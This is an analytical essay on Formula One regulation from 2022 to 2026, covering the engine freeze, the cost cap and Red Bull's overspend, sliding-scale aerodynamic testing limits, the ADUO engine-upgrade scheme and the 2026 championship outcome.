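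The freeze came in two steps during 2022. The combustion engine, the turbocharger and its attached motor, the fuel and the oil were frozen on 1 March. The battery, the other electric motor and the control electronics followed on 1 September. Manufacturers could still ask to make reliability fixes, as they could in the V8 years. The freeze lasted until the end of 2025, when new power units replaced the old ones.

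Red Bull had complained about the V8 freeze when it believed its engine was weak, but it now supported a freeze because it expected its engine to become weak without one. Both positions suited its interests. Competitors tend to favour a limit when they expect it to help them, so a team that does well after a freeze may have been right about its prospects when it voted. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a freeze from the reasons teams supported it.

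The freeze was better timed than in 2014, because the hybrids were eight years old and manufacturers had a chance to improve them first. Writing in early 2021, Hughes expected that year's permitted changes to make the field more level, with large gains for Ferrari and Honda. Honda did gain, and Red Bull finished second in 2021 and won the 2022 and 2023 titles with engines that Honda continued to build. Its sister team, AlphaTauri, used the same engine in 2022 and 2023 but finished ninth and eighth.

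### One engine, four different results

Four teams raced the Mercedes power unit throughout the freeze. Since 2016 the rules have required a manufacturer to supply its customers with the same power unit that the FIA approved for its own team (*F1 engine customers to get same-year power units from 2016*). Before then, a customer could receive an older model, as Marussia did from Ferrari in 2015. The table shows where the four Mercedes-powered teams finished in the constructors' championship.

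| Season | Mercedes | McLaren | Aston Martin | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 10th |
| 2023 | 2nd | 4th | 5th | 7th |
| 2024 | 4th | 1st | 5th | 9th |
| 2025 | 2nd | 1st | 7th | 5th |

In 2022, teams using the same Mercedes engine finished everywhere from third to last. McLaren was behind Mercedes that year but became champion two years later, even though neither team could develop a more powerful engine in the meantime. Mercedes lost its lead over McLaren despite being able to design its engine and car together, while McLaren had to fit its car around another company's engine.

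The engine cannot explain the differences between these four teams, which makes the comparison unusually clean. But the comparison doesn't show which of the other factors mattered most, because the teams had different designers, drivers, wind tunnels and budgets, and all of them were responding to the new aerodynamic rules of 2022.

### Renault falls behind again

Renault lost the most under the 2022 freeze. By then it supplied only its own team, Alpine, because McLaren had left for Mercedes in 2021. Press reports in 2023 put its engine 20 to 30 bhp behind the others, which were close to each other in power. Horner had claimed a similar deficit in 2010, but the hybrids were more powerful than the V8s, so the 2023 deficit was a smaller share of total power.

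Alpine, Renault's team, asked for help with its engine. The FIA's own analysis found a notable gap between the engines, and in July 2023 the manufacturers agreed to look for a solution. They failed to agree on one that autumn, and Renault's engine stayed as it was. In 2009, Renault's rivals had unanimously allowed it to improve its V8. A remedy that depends on competitors' goodwill is unreliable. For the 2026 engines, the FIA wrote help for slower manufacturers into the rules in advance, under a system called Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities (ADUO).

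Alpine's lack of engine power was only part of its problem. The team finished fourth in 2022, ahead of McLaren and two other teams with Mercedes engines, then sixth in 2023 and 2024, and tenth and last in 2025. The freeze kept Renault from closing the gap in engine power, but that gap stayed roughly constant, so it can't by itself explain Alpine's fall.

In September 2024 Renault announced that it would stop making Formula One engines after 2025. Alpine would buy its engines from Mercedes, and the factory at Viry-Châtillon, near Paris, would become an engineering centre for Renault and Alpine. Cost is a more likely reason for the exit than being stuck behind. A team can buy engines for much less than it costs to develop them, and Renault no longer had any customers to share the development cost. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues predicted that a follower in a patent race gives up when it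 has no way to jump ahead, but Renault left just as the freeze was ending and the new designs for 2026 gave every manufacturer a chance to catch up.

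## Spending limits from 2009 to 2026

Under an engine freeze, a team with more money can still buy better equipment and hire more engineers. The teams first tried to limit spending in 2009, through an agreement among themselves that lasted less than three years. The FIA introduced a compulsory cost cap in 2021.

### The voluntary agreement of 2009

In 2009 the FIA's president, Max Mosley, wanted to impose a budget cap, and most teams threatened to start a rival championship rather than accept it. They preferred to choose their own cost cuts. The Formula One Teams' Association (FOTA) had already proposed cheaper engines and gearboxes and less use of wind tunnels and airflow simulation. It also aimed to halve spending on aerodynamic development from 2009 to 2010.

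The two sides settled in June. The FIA gave up its cap, and the teams adopted the Resource Restriction Agreement, which was meant to return spending to the levels of the early 1990s. Autosport's *New Concorde Agreement finally signed* (2009) describes it as part of a wider set of cost cuts. The agreement limited each team's staff numbers and its spending on outside suppliers. Nextgen-Auto, citing the Italian magazine Autosprint, later reported limits of 415 staff and €20 million of operational spending, excluding engines and transmissions.

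The agreement depended on the teams trusting one another's accounts. Rivals suspected Red Bull, the champion in 2010 and 2011, of spending more than it should, which Red Bull denied. The teams failed to agree on how to proceed at the 2011 Brazilian Grand Prix, and Ferrari and Red Bull then gave notice that they were leaving the association, according to Autosport's *Ferrari and Red Bull Racing withdraw from FOTA*. Their departure was public by 2 December, the date of Motorsport Week's *Red Bull and Ferrari confirm split from FOTA* (2011). RaceFans pointed out that McLaren and Mercedes then had little choice but to follow, because otherwise they would be restricting only themselves.

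Red Bull won the title in both full seasons under the agreement and in the two seasons after it. The limits therefore don't appear to have helped its rivals, but this is weak evidence because the richest teams could leave the agreement whenever they liked.

### What the cost cap covers

For the next nine seasons, teams could spend as much as they could raise. Estimates for 2019 put Mercedes's spending at about $484 million and Williams's at $141 million. Mercedes won the championship that year, and Williams finished last with one point. Such totals usually include drivers' pay and other costs that the later cap excluded, so they don't show exactly how much each team had to cut. But a cap of around $145 million meant deep cuts for Mercedes and few or none for Williams.

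The base cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025, according to Barretto (2026) in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* It rose to $215 million in 2026. The FIA's *Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2024) set the $135 million for a season of 21 races and added $1.8 million for each extra race and $300,000 for each sprint, a shorter race held on the Saturday. The 2025 season had 24 races and six sprints, so each team could spend $142.2 million before any adjustment for inflation.

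Besides marketing and the pay of drivers and the three other highest earners, the cap excludes rent and other property costs, and the cost of teams' legal, finance and personnel departments. It also excludes what a customer team pays for its engines, up to a maximum that the FIA sets. Staff bonuses are excluded up to a ceiling, which is slightly higher for successful teams. The FIA's *Section D* (2026), the current spending rules for teams, sets the ceiling at $14.5 million for the champion, or for a team that finishes higher than in any of the three previous seasons, and $12 million for everyone else.

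### Equipment and buildings

Equipment that lasts for years needs separate treatment, because a team could otherwise avoid the cap by buying machines instead of paying for work. Until 2025 the FIA left depreciation, the yearly loss in an asset's value, out of the cost cap and set a separate limit on capital spending. Barretto gives that limit as $36 million over a rolling four years. The FIA's own table shows higher figures that varied by team:

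| Teams | Capital limit for the period ending in 2024 | Limit for periods ending in 2025 to 2028, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Red Bull, Mercedes, Ferrari | $51 million | $42 million |
| McLaren, Alpine, Aston Martin | $58 million | $49 million |
| AlphaTauri, Sauber, Haas, Williams | $65 million | $56 million |

The extra room let smaller teams replace old equipment faster than the leading teams could. In 2026 the FIA abolished the separate limit and began counting depreciation of plant and equipment under the main cap. If a team buys a $10 million machine that will last ten years, the purchase now uses up $1 million of its cap each year, leaving less for other work on the car.

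This change has mixed effects on leaders. A team that recently bought many new machines must now fit their depreciation within the cap. But a fully depreciated machine adds nothing to costs under the cap, so a team with old equipment that still works well has an advantage over one that must buy its own. The FIA stopped teams from increasing that advantage by writing down machines early. If a team did this between 2023 and 2025 and uses the machine for racing from 2026 onwards, it must add the amount back to its costs. Land and buildings remain outside the cap.

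### How much of the 2026 increase is new money

Most of the rise from $135 million to $215 million comes from counting more costs. Barretto calls the change "roughly neutral overall". Besides depreciation, teams now have to count more of their engineers' pay. Under the old rules, a team could leave out half of an engineer's salary if it could prove that the engineer spent half the year on other projects. Now it must normally count the whole salary, unless the other work falls into a few categories, such as supplying engines or parts to customer teams.

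Some changes give teams more room under the cap. Catering and health and safety costs no longer count toward it, and neither do any compulsory social security payments by employers. Previously, a team could exclude only the part of those payments that exceeded 13.8% of its pay bill. Neither Barretto nor the FIA gives an amount for each change, so we can't calculate how much a team's real budget rose or fell.

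The new rules also adjust for wages in different countries. The FIA divides the average wage in a team's country by a weighted average across all the teams' countries. If the result is 1.25 and the team's eligible pay is $50 million, only $40 million counts toward the cap. This helps Audi, which bought the Swiss-based Sauber team. Without the adjustment, a team in Switzerland could hire fewer engineers under the same cap than a team in Britain.

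Engine makers have their own cap, which Barretto puts at $95 million a year, plus inflation, from 2023 to 2025, when they were developing the 2026 power units. New manufacturers could spend an extra $10 million in each of the first two years and $5 million in the third, for a total of $310 million, about 9% more than the $285 million allowed to established makers. The cap rose to $190 million in 2026, partly to cover the cost of building and servicing engines for races, and partly because the FIA dropped a separate capital limit for engine makers.

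### Red Bull's overspend

In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded the cap in the cap's first year. Red Bull had reported costs of £114.3 million against a limit of £118.0 million. The FIA found that Red Bull had wrongly left out £5.6 million, including some catering and social security costs, and had overspent by £1.86 million, or 1.6%. If Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly, the excess would have been £0.43 million, or 0.4%.

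Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing for a year. Fines do not count towards the cap, so the team could pay without spending less on the car. Its driver Max Verstappen kept the drivers' title he had won in 2021. A long delay before any penalty is hard to avoid under this kind of rule, because teams submit their accounts for a season by 31 March of the following year, and the FIA then has to check them.

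Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 while serving most of the penalty, but the cut in testing may still have had an effect. The 2023 car was well advanced when the penalty began, and less testing in one year may affect the next year's car. Red Bull lost the constructors' championship in 2024, but McLaren had improved a great deal by then, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much the penalty contributed.

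The FIA now treats an overspend of 2% or more as a material breach, for which its judges must deduct championship points. In 2021 the threshold was 5%. At the current cap, a team could overspend by nearly $4.3 million without an automatic loss of points. Red Bull's 1.6% overspend would still be a minor breach, for which the judges can deduct points but don't have to.

### Knowledge from outside the racing team

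A team could also get around the cap by doing useful research in another part of its business. Several teams have engineering divisions that sell their skills to other industries. Mercedes's Applied Science division, for example, has worked on America's Cup yachts, according to RaceFans' *FIA clarifies F1's budget cap regulations through TD45 update* (2023). These businesses are legitimate, and some existed long before the cap. But Autosport reported suspicions that some teams were using them to develop ideas outside the cap and passing the results to the racing team for free.

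The FIA responded in 2023 with a technical directive, TD45. A racing team that uses technology or other intellectual property from such a division must now count the cost under its cap. The FIA backdated the directive to 1 January 2023, according to The Race's *How FIA's trying to close an F1 team 'side project' loophole*.

The FIA's 2024 regulations also contained a look-back rule, which remains in force. If a division spends $3 million a year for two years on a project that qualifies as non-racing work, and the project stops qualifying in the third year, the team must add the whole $6 million to that year's costs. This discourages a team from waiting until research has succeeded before deciding to use it in racing. Enforcement depends on whether the FIA can trace the work, which is easier for a drawing or software than for something an engineer has learned.

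### Red Bull's lead after the 2022 reset

The 2022 rules let teams use ground effect, in which the shape of the car's underside speeds up the air passing beneath it and pulls the car towards the track. The FIA had banned aerodynamic work on the new cars during 2020, so the richest teams could not use their last uncapped year to develop the aerodynamics. Teams did most of that work in 2021, under the cap.

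In 2022, Mercedes built a car that bounced at speed, and the team finished third. Red Bull won 17 of the 22 races that year and all but one in 2023, and its winning margin in the championship nearly doubled. A simple model of diminishing returns predicts that the gap would shrink, and that it would shrink fastest just after a reset. Neither the cap nor the engine freeze prevented Red Bull from pulling away for two seasons.

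### How McLaren caught up

McLaren finished fifth in 2022 and was champion two years later. The table shows its points as a percentage of the best other team's, so a figure above 100% means McLaren won the championship.

| Season | McLaren's points | Best other team | McLaren's points as a share of that team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 275 | Mercedes, 613.5 | 45% |
| 2022 | 159 | Red Bull, 759 | 21% |
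| 2023 | 302 | Red Bull, 860 | 35% |
| 2024 | 666 | Ferrari, 652 | 102% |
| 2025 | 833 | Mercedes, 469 | 178% |
| 2026, one race left | 456 | Mercedes, 709 | 64% |

The 2025 points come from GPFans' *Así terminó el campeonato de CONSTRUCTORES tras el GP de Abu Dhabi* (2025).

McLaren improved suddenly during 2023, which the yearly totals don't show. In the first eight races it scored 17 points to Red Bull's 321. It then introduced a heavily revised car in Austria, and in the remaining 14 races it scored 285 points to Red Bull's 539. It went from scoring 5% of Red Bull's total to 53%, while the cap, the technical rules and the engine stayed the same. This spurt fits Sood's account of technologies better than the simple model's smooth convergence.

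Other things besides money had changed at McLaren. Andrea Stella became team principal in December 2022 and reorganised the technical department in March 2023. In August 2023 McLaren opened its own wind tunnel, having previously rented one in Cologne. The new tunnel opened too late to explain the team's improvement in Austria that July, but it may have helped with the cars that won the next two titles. The rules also allowed lower-placed teams more aerodynamic testing throughout this period.

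After winning the 2025 drivers' title, McLaren's Lando Norris said his team had developed its car far more than any other, and that the cap and the testing limits had worked in its favour, considering where it had been three years earlier (Gazzetta.gr, *Η μάχη που δεν είδαμε ποτέ στη φετινή σεζόν*, 2025). The cap stopped Red Bull, Ferrari and Mercedes from responding to McLaren's improvements with much larger budgets. But it did not make McLaren's engineers better at finding improvements, and other teams under the same cap, including Alpine and Aston Martin, did not rise comparably.

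### The 2026 championship

The FIA changed both the cars and the engines for 2026. The new power units get about half their power from electricity, and the rules no longer allow the deep underfloor tunnels that teams had spent four years working on. Mercedes had won only seven races in those four years, according to *Toto Wolff reflects on Mercedes' non-title years* (Vinel and Faturos, 2026). Mercedes then won the first six races of 2026 and clinched the title in Brazil.

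The table shows the standings after Brazil (*New F1 championship standings after the Brazil Grand Prix*, 2026) and before the final race in Abu Dhabi (El Destape, *GP de Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

| Team | After 20 races | After 22 races | Wins in 22 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 652 | 709 | 13 |
| Ferrari | 512 | 531 | 2 |
| Red Bull | 415 | 456 | 4 |
| McLaren | 398 | 456 | 3 |
| Racing Bulls | 112 | 116 | 0 |
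| Alpine | 69 | 87 | 0 |
| Haas | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Audi | 28 | 29 | 0 |
| Williams | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Aston Martin | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Cadillac | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top two places were settled before Abu Dhabi. Red Bull and McLaren were level on points for third.

Mercedes won the first six races but only seven of the next 16. Verstappen scored more points than any other driver in those 16, according to F1-Fansite's *Verstappen locks P2 while McLaren and Red Bull stay level* (2026). His Red Bull used an engine from the team's own new engine company, so a first-time manufacturer became competitive within one season.

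The championship margin shows almost none of this. In the two races after Brazil, Mercedes scored 57 points and McLaren 58, while Ferrari scored only 19. Mercedes's lead over second-placed Ferrari therefore grew from 140 points to 178, or 25% of Mercedes's total, even though several teams could now beat Mercedes. Those teams took points from one another as well as from Mercedes.

McLaren, Alpine and Williams also had Mercedes engines, and their results again differed widely. The reset ended McLaren's time in first place, as the previous one had ended Mercedes's, but McLaren still finished the year much closer to the leader than in 2022 or 2023.

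### Whether the cap protects leaders

Mercedes, Ferrari and Red Bull entered 2021 with simulators, software and experienced departments that they had built with much larger budgets, and they kept all of these under the cap. Smaller teams had higher capital limits, but these offset the advantage only modestly. The highest and lowest limits differed by $14 million over four years, whereas Mercedes had outspent Williams by an estimated $343 million in 2019 alone.

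Money spent on facilities does not produce results quickly, though. Aston Martin opened a new factory in 2023 and a new wind tunnel in 2025. It also hired Adrian Newey from Red Bull, whose salary can be excluded from the cap as one of the team's three highest. The team finished seventh in 2025 and had only seven points after 22 races in 2026. It switched to Honda engines in 2026, so that year's poor result may have little to do with its facilities.

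The cap can also protect a leader by slowing the recovery of rivals that have made a mistake. Before 2021, a rich team with a bad car could pay for a new one. Nikolas Tombazis, who runs the FIA's single-seater department, has acknowledged that teams can no longer spend their way out of trouble. If one team designs the right car for a new set of rules, its strongest rivals may need longer to respond than they would without a cap.

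Mercedes's experience after 2022 only partly fits this argument. The team took four years to return to the top, but Wolff's account, as Vinel and Faturos report it, is mostly about failing to understand the problem. The team would get something wrong, believe it had worked out why, then discover it hadn't. More money would have paid for more attempts and might have shortened the search, but Mercedes would still have had to work out which explanation was right. McLaren's 2023 season also shows that a team could recover within the cap if it found the right changes.

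Wolff does not think an unlimited budget would have solved the problem. Asked in 2025 whether Mercedes could have recovered faster without the cap, he told Gazzetta.gr that Red Bull and Ferrari had the same financial resources, so the three would have ended up in another spending race, and McLaren might not have been at the front with them. This is a good point about the top three teams, because extra spending by all of them would largely cancel out. His answer also suggests that the cap most helped a strong team just below the richest group.

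After the 2026 title, Wolff and Andrew Shovlin, Mercedes's trackside engineering director, gave different reasons for expecting no more long periods of dominance. Wolff credited the professionalism of modern teams, and in F1-Fansite's *Wolff warns Mercedes faces tougher title fight next year* (2026) he described how quickly a dominant team could fall behind when its upgrades didn't work. Shovlin's reason was the cost cap. Mee's *Why Mercedes says a repeat of its 2014-2021 dominance is "impossible"* (2026) reports that he called another run of eight titles "really impossible" under the cap. He also said that not winning in previous years had helped Mercedes in 2026.

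The results are consistent with Shovlin's view but don't settle it. Red Bull and McLaren each won two titles in a row under the cap before losing to another team. Without a cap, Ferrari also won two in a row, in 2007 and 2008, and Brawn won only one. Mercedes's eight titles were exceptional even when spending was unlimited, so five seasons without another long run are weak evidence for his view.

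There is clearer evidence that the cap has not helped the slower teams. Mercedes, Ferrari, Red Bull and McLaren took the top four places in 2019, before the cap, with 84% of the points. They took 81% in 2025 and 88% in the first 22 races of 2026. The slower teams may have come closer on lap time without scoring more. The title has moved among a few strong teams, and no team from the lower half of the 2019 table has come close to winning it.

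### Cadillac's first season

Cadillac, a General Motors brand, joined in 2026 as the eleventh team and the first new one since Haas in 2016. The timing should have helped, because it was the first year of a rules reset and the cap stopped established teams from spending several times as much as a newcomer. The FIA also applies the cap to a new team in the year before its first season, so Cadillac could not spend without limit in 2025 to prepare.

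Cadillac had scored no points after 22 races. Its engine does not explain this, because Ferrari supplied it and was second in the championship. Its drivers, Sergio Pérez and Valtteri Bottas, had both won races for leading teams. Cadillac lacked the data, methods and working relationships that other teams had built up over many seasons, which a reset does not make obsolete as it does a car design.

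A score of zero may exaggerate the gap, since only the first ten cars in a Grand Prix score points and Cadillac could have improved a lot without reaching tenth. Williams and Aston Martin, with far more experience, had only 16 and 7 points. Haas, by contrast, scored 29 points in its first season in 2016, when its rivals had no spending limit. But it bought many of its parts from Ferrari and had spent longer preparing than most new teams. According to Barretto, General Motors plans to replace Cadillac's Ferrari engines with its own in 2029, which will require the team to build another large body of knowledge from the beginning.

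## Rules that give slower competitors more development

Formula One allots aerodynamic testing in reverse championship order, and since 2026 it has also given extra upgrades to the makers of weaker engines. These rules allow the leader less development than an equal cap would, so they are a harder test of whether it can keep its lead. At the start of 2026, Cadillac could do about 64% more wind-tunnel and simulation work than McLaren, the reigning champion, but it scored no points in its first 22 races.

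### How the FIA meters aerodynamic testing

The sliding scale is meant to help weaker teams catch up, according to RaceFans' *F1 teams banned from working on 2026 car designs* (2023). The FIA's current operational rules, *Section F* (2026), limit wind tunnel use, computing, and the number of new car shapes a team may simulate.

A run begins each time the air in the tunnel rises above 5 metres a second and ends when it next falls below that speed. The team can't alter the shape of the model during a run, so trying a different front wing takes another run. It can raise or lower the model, steer the front wheels, turn the model relative to the air and adjust the movable flaps on the wings, so one run can measure one design in many positions. The limit on moving air counts only time above 15 metres a second, but occupancy also includes the time between runs while staff change parts.

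For simulations, the FIA counts a shape the first time a team solves the airflow around it. The team can simulate that shape again at a different ride height without it counting as a new shape, but every run uses some of the team's computing allowance. The formula for allocation unit hours uses elapsed time, so the time processors spend waiting for data from one another also counts. It also uses the highest clock speed the processors could have reached during the run, even if they ran more slowly. Teams must use CPUs for these simulations until 2028, when the FIA plans to allow GPUs.

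This formula treats two processors with the same number of cores and the same clock speed equally, even if one does more calculations in each cycle. A team can therefore simulate more by choosing better hardware, although the FIA accepts only hardware that every team could obtain. Teams can also simulate more by using better software, or by simulating only half the car where the airflow is symmetrical.

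The computing limit does not cover preparing the simulation or analysing the results, and the FIA classes machine learning on those results as analysis. A team with good data scientists may therefore learn more than its rivals from the same allowance.

The team in seventh place gets the baseline. The champion gets 70% of it, and each lower place adds five percentage points, up to 115% for tenth place or lower and for new teams. The table shows the limits for each of the year's six testing periods.

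| Limit per testing period | Baseline (100%) | Champion (70%) | Tenth or lower, or new team (115%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 320 | 224 | 368 |
| Hours with the air moving | 80 | 56 | 92 |
| Hours occupying the tunnel | 400 | 280 | 460 |
| New car shapes simulated | 2,000 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| Computing (million allocation unit hours) | 6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

If processors ran at 3 GHz day and night for eight weeks, the champion would use up its computing allowance with about 1,040 cores, and the last-placed team with about 1,710. Every team has the same average amount of computing for each new shape, 3,000 units, or 1,000 of those cores working for an hour. The last-placed team can therefore try more ideas, though it can't necessarily simulate each one in more detail.

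The FIA sets testing allowances by the previous season's final order for the first three periods of the year and by the current standings for the rest. Haas fell from sixth in the middle of 2025 to eighth at the end, which gave it 32 more wind-tunnel runs and 200 more simulated shapes in each period from January, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*.

A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its later allowance. If it makes 325 runs when the limit is 320, it may make only 270 in the next period. Teams must also keep a time-stamped image of every wind-tunnel run and store the details of every simulation for two years, so the FIA can check what they tested.

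### Winning with the smallest allowance

The reigning champion kept its title in two of the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, despite starting each with the smallest allowance of research computing. The technical rules were stable throughout. Red Bull kept its title in 2023, when it was also serving a testing penalty for overspending, and lost it to McLaren in 2024. McLaren kept its title in 2025.

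The handicap is much smaller between the teams competing for the title than between first and last. Second place gets 7% more testing than the champion, third place 14% more and fourth place 21% more. If engineers test their most promising ideas first, the extra runs probably help less than the earlier ones.

The handicap is also weaker because much of the work on a car happens the year before it races. McLaren finished fourth in 2023, so on the current scale it had 85% of the baseline during the first half of 2024. The team began 2025 on 70%, but some of its work from the first half of 2024 may have gone into its 2025 car.

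The best evidence that the scale helps challengers is McLaren's improvement in 2023. McLaren had finished fifth in 2022, which gave it 90% of the baseline testing allowance. Red Bull had 63% after its penalty, so McLaren could do about 43% more testing. But Alpine, which had finished fourth in 2022, also had much more testing than Red Bull in early 2023, and it fell to sixth. Williams had finished last in 2022 and so had the largest allowance. It rose to seventh in 2023, then dropped to ninth in 2024.

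According to RaceFans, the FIA banned early aerodynamic work on the 2026 cars to limit how big an advantage any team could build up. When the ban ended in January 2025, Mercedes was allowed about 21% more testing than McLaren because Mercedes had finished fourth in 2024. Mercedes won the 2026 title. Williams, ninth in 2024, was allowed even more testing than Mercedes but scored only 16 points in the first 22 races of 2026. The extra testing may have helped Mercedes, but Williams couldn't turn it into a fast car.

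### How engine makers qualify for extra upgrades

The FIA introduced ADUO, its scheme for extra engine upgrades, to stop manufacturers from being locked into an uncompetitive design, as RACER reported when the scheme was approved in October 2025.

The FIA measures each manufacturer's internal combustion engine (ICE) during races and compares it with the best one. The FIA's explainer *Power Ups* (2026) lists the main inputs to this ICE Performance Index as torque, engine speed and the electric motor's power, weighted by how much engine power affects lap time. The FIA doesn't correct for fluid temperatures or the car's external aerodynamics, though both can affect the result.

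A manufacturer qualifies if its index is at least 2% below the best. The upgrades in the table come from the technical rules, the FIA's *Section C* (2026), the test hours from the operational rules, and the spending relief from the FIA's *Section E* (2026).

| Gap to the best combustion engine | Extra upgrades | Extra test hours per review period | Spending relief per review period |
|---|---|---|---|
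| Under 2% | None | 0 | $0 |
| 2% to under 4% | 1 this season, 1 next season | 70 | $3 million |
| 4% to under 6% | 2 this season, 2 next season | 110 | $4.65 million |
| 6% to under 8% | 2 this season, 2 next season | 150 | $6.35 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 2 this season, 2 next season | 190 | $8 million |
| 10% or more | 2 this season, 2 next season | 230 | $11 million |

An upgrade is a new approved version of the power unit and can change several parts at once. The tokens of 2014 to 2016 covered changes to individual parts, though press reports often call these upgrades tokens too. According to PlanetF1, most components are eligible, with exceptions such as the fuel pump, injectors and many sensors. A manufacturer can also upgrade its battery and electric motor, although the index doesn't measure them.

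A manufacturer receives upgrades only the first time it qualifies in a season. Upgrades granted for the following season are added to any it earns in that season. A manufacturer at least 4% behind in both 2026 and 2027 could therefore introduce two upgrades in 2026 and four in 2027. Unused upgrades expire at the end of the season for which the FIA granted them.

The test hours are for running engines on a test bench, and only time above 7,500 revolutions a minute counts. A manufacturer can split the extra hours and money between the current year and the next. A manufacturer 3% behind in all three periods could spend an extra $9 million, nearly 5% of the $190 million cap. One that was 10% or more behind could spend an extra $33 million, or about 17%.

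A manufacturer at least 10% behind can also spend up to $8 million more in its first season. This works more like a loan than the additional allowance Autosport described, because the manufacturer must subtract what it uses from its spending room in its third, fourth and fifth seasons.

The FIA's Nikolas Tombazis says that ADUO is relief from the cost cap, not a "balance of performance" system. Such systems, like the one Autosport describes in the World Endurance Championship, deliberately slow the fastest cars. ADUO leaves the best engine alone and gives the others a chance to improve. The FIA's offer for 2010 would instead have cut the power of the stronger engines.

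### The dispute over the 2026 ranking

The FIA planned to review the engines after races 6, 12 and 18. Events in the Middle East disrupted the races in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, so the first period covered only five races, from Australia to Canada. The second covered Monaco to Hungary, and the third covered the Netherlands to the United States.

Mercedes won all five races in the first period, but the FIA ranked Red Bull's combustion engine first and put Mercedes between 2% and 4% behind. Mercedes therefore got one extra upgrade in 2026 and another in 2027. Ferrari, Audi and Honda were more than 4% behind, so each got two upgrades a year, while Red Bull got none.

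Red Bull's complaint to the FIA delayed publication of the results. Motorsport.com's *Why Red Bull has F1's top-ranked engine* (2026) reports that Red Bull's team principal, Laurent Mekies, said there was "not a single data point" showing that the team had the best engine. The team pointed to its larger deficit at circuits where power matters most. Motorsport.com attributes part of that deficit to how well the power unit manages electrical energy, which the index doesn't measure. Red Bull could only ask the FIA to check the facts in the assessment, and the check did not change the result.

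In late August the FIA published the first two reviews together and confirmed the ranking. *FIA reveals latest engine ranking for ADUO* says the results did not account for a new power unit that Honda introduced at the Dutch Grand Prix. Honda's chief engineer, Shintaro Orihara, thought the FIA's measurement of his engine was fair.

The second review brought no further upgrades, but this doesn't mean the gaps had stayed the same, because Mercedes, Ferrari, Audi and Honda had already received their upgrades for the season. Motorsport.com described the third review as Red Bull's remaining chance, but under the technical rules issued in April, a manufacturer that doesn't qualify in either of the first two periods can't qualify in the third.

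On 10 November the FIA announced the third review, again with no new upgrades. It said that the gaps to the best engine had changed but not by how much (Cobb, 2026, *FIA reveals latest ADUO results in final review of 2026 F1 season*). The announcement therefore doesn't show whether the upgrades helped slower manufacturers catch up.

Cobb writes that Red Bull effectively faced an engine freeze while its rivals could introduce upgrades. Red Bull's results still improved during the season. According to Motorsport.com, the team had begun the year with a poor chassis, which it could develop without ADUO.

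Red Bull had also helped shape the rule that worked against it. The FIA had wanted to consider championship standings, but people familiar with the talks told Motorsport.com that Red Bull was among those opposed. As a new manufacturer, Red Bull could reasonably have expected a weak engine in a good car, and a high standing might then have prevented it from getting an upgrade. Tombazis had also wanted to allow for turbocharger size, but the manufacturers preferred a simpler measure. Ferrari had chosen a small turbocharger that gave it better starts but less power, and it then received upgrades under ADUO partly because of that choice.

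### Whether Mercedes held back power

The ranking raises the suspicion that Mercedes deliberately ran its engine below full power. It had a reason to, because a manufacturer gets an upgrade, test hours and money only if its engine is at least 2% behind. Mercedes was also winning often enough to give up some speed.

Mercedes would have found it hard to hide that it was holding back engine power. The rule that customers get the same power unit as the manufacturer's own team also covers the control software and how the teams run the unit. Holding back would therefore have slowed McLaren, a Mercedes customer and the reigning champion, which had good reason to object. Mercedes would also have had to estimate the power of the best rival engine to aim for a particular gap.

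Mercedes's later results also count against the idea that it was holding back. Once the FIA had granted the upgrade, Mercedes could have turned up the power without losing the upgrade. Instead, the team began to win less often, and Motorsport.com understood that the gaps had stayed broadly the same through the second review. Mercedes still had some reason to hold back, because spending relief depends on each period's result, but $3 million seems too little to justify losing races.

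The simpler explanation is that the index covers only part of the power unit. Under the original 2026 rules, the combustion engine produces about 400 kW and the electric side up to 350 kW, according to the FIA's *A New Era of Competition*. Suppose Mercedes's combustion engine produced 388 kW, 3% less than a 400 kW Red Bull engine. Mercedes could make up the difference by averaging 12 kW more from its electric motor. Even if both motors had the same maximum power, Mercedes could do this by recovering more energy or using it at better moments.

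Wolff has acknowledged that Mercedes had the best complete power unit, and Mekies agreed. This is compatible with the FIA's ranking, which covers only the combustion engines. The FIA doesn't correct for temperature, which may also explain some of the gap. A team that accepts hotter fluids in order to use smaller cooling openings may reduce drag but lose a little engine power, and the FIA would count that loss as a deficit.

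The FIA keeps the detailed measurements confidential, so outsiders can't rule out deliberate restraint. But the published results don't imply it, and the index's limited scope is enough to explain how the most successful manufacturer qualified for help.

Tombazis stands by the measurements but accepts that the system needs refinement. As of August, the discussions had not produced detailed proposals, and any change needs the manufacturers' approval. F1Technical reports that the FIA has separately approved changes for 2027 and 2028 that will move the power split towards 60% combustion and 40% electric. The index would then cover more of the power unit but still exclude the electric side.

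Red Bull can next qualify for extra development after the first six races of 2027. It can make some upgrades before then, because the technical rules also list parts that every manufacturer may upgrade at the start of each season from 2027.

### Red Bull and Audi as new engine makers

Red Bull and Audi both raced their own Formula One power units for the first time in 2026, but both employed people who had already built successful Formula One engines. Red Bull set up its engine company in 2021, which gave it more than four years to prepare. It hired Ben Hodgkinson from Mercedes's engine division as technical director, along with several of his colleagues. Audi announced its entry in 2022 and later put its project under Mattia Binotto, who had run Ferrari's engine department and then its racing team.

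The slightly higher spending limit for new manufacturers helped, but the reset probably mattered more, because every manufacturer had to design a new power unit. Before the season, Mark Rushbrook, the head of Ford Performance, said in Gazzetta.gr's *Red Bull και Ford δηλώνουν έτοιμες για την ώρα της αλήθειας* that established manufacturers had more experience with combustion engines. He doubted that Red Bull would be far behind, because everyone faced the same theoretical limit and what mattered was how efficiently each company approached it, which is also the reasoning behind the model of diminishing returns.

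His confidence was justified for the combustion engine. Red Bull's was the best in its first season, although its electrical side was weaker. Audi was more than 4% behind and had scored 29 points after 22 races. Experience didn't guarantee a good result, since Ferrari and Honda were also more than 4% behind. Honda's engine was slow and unreliable at the start of the season, which Autosport attributes to delays in its development.

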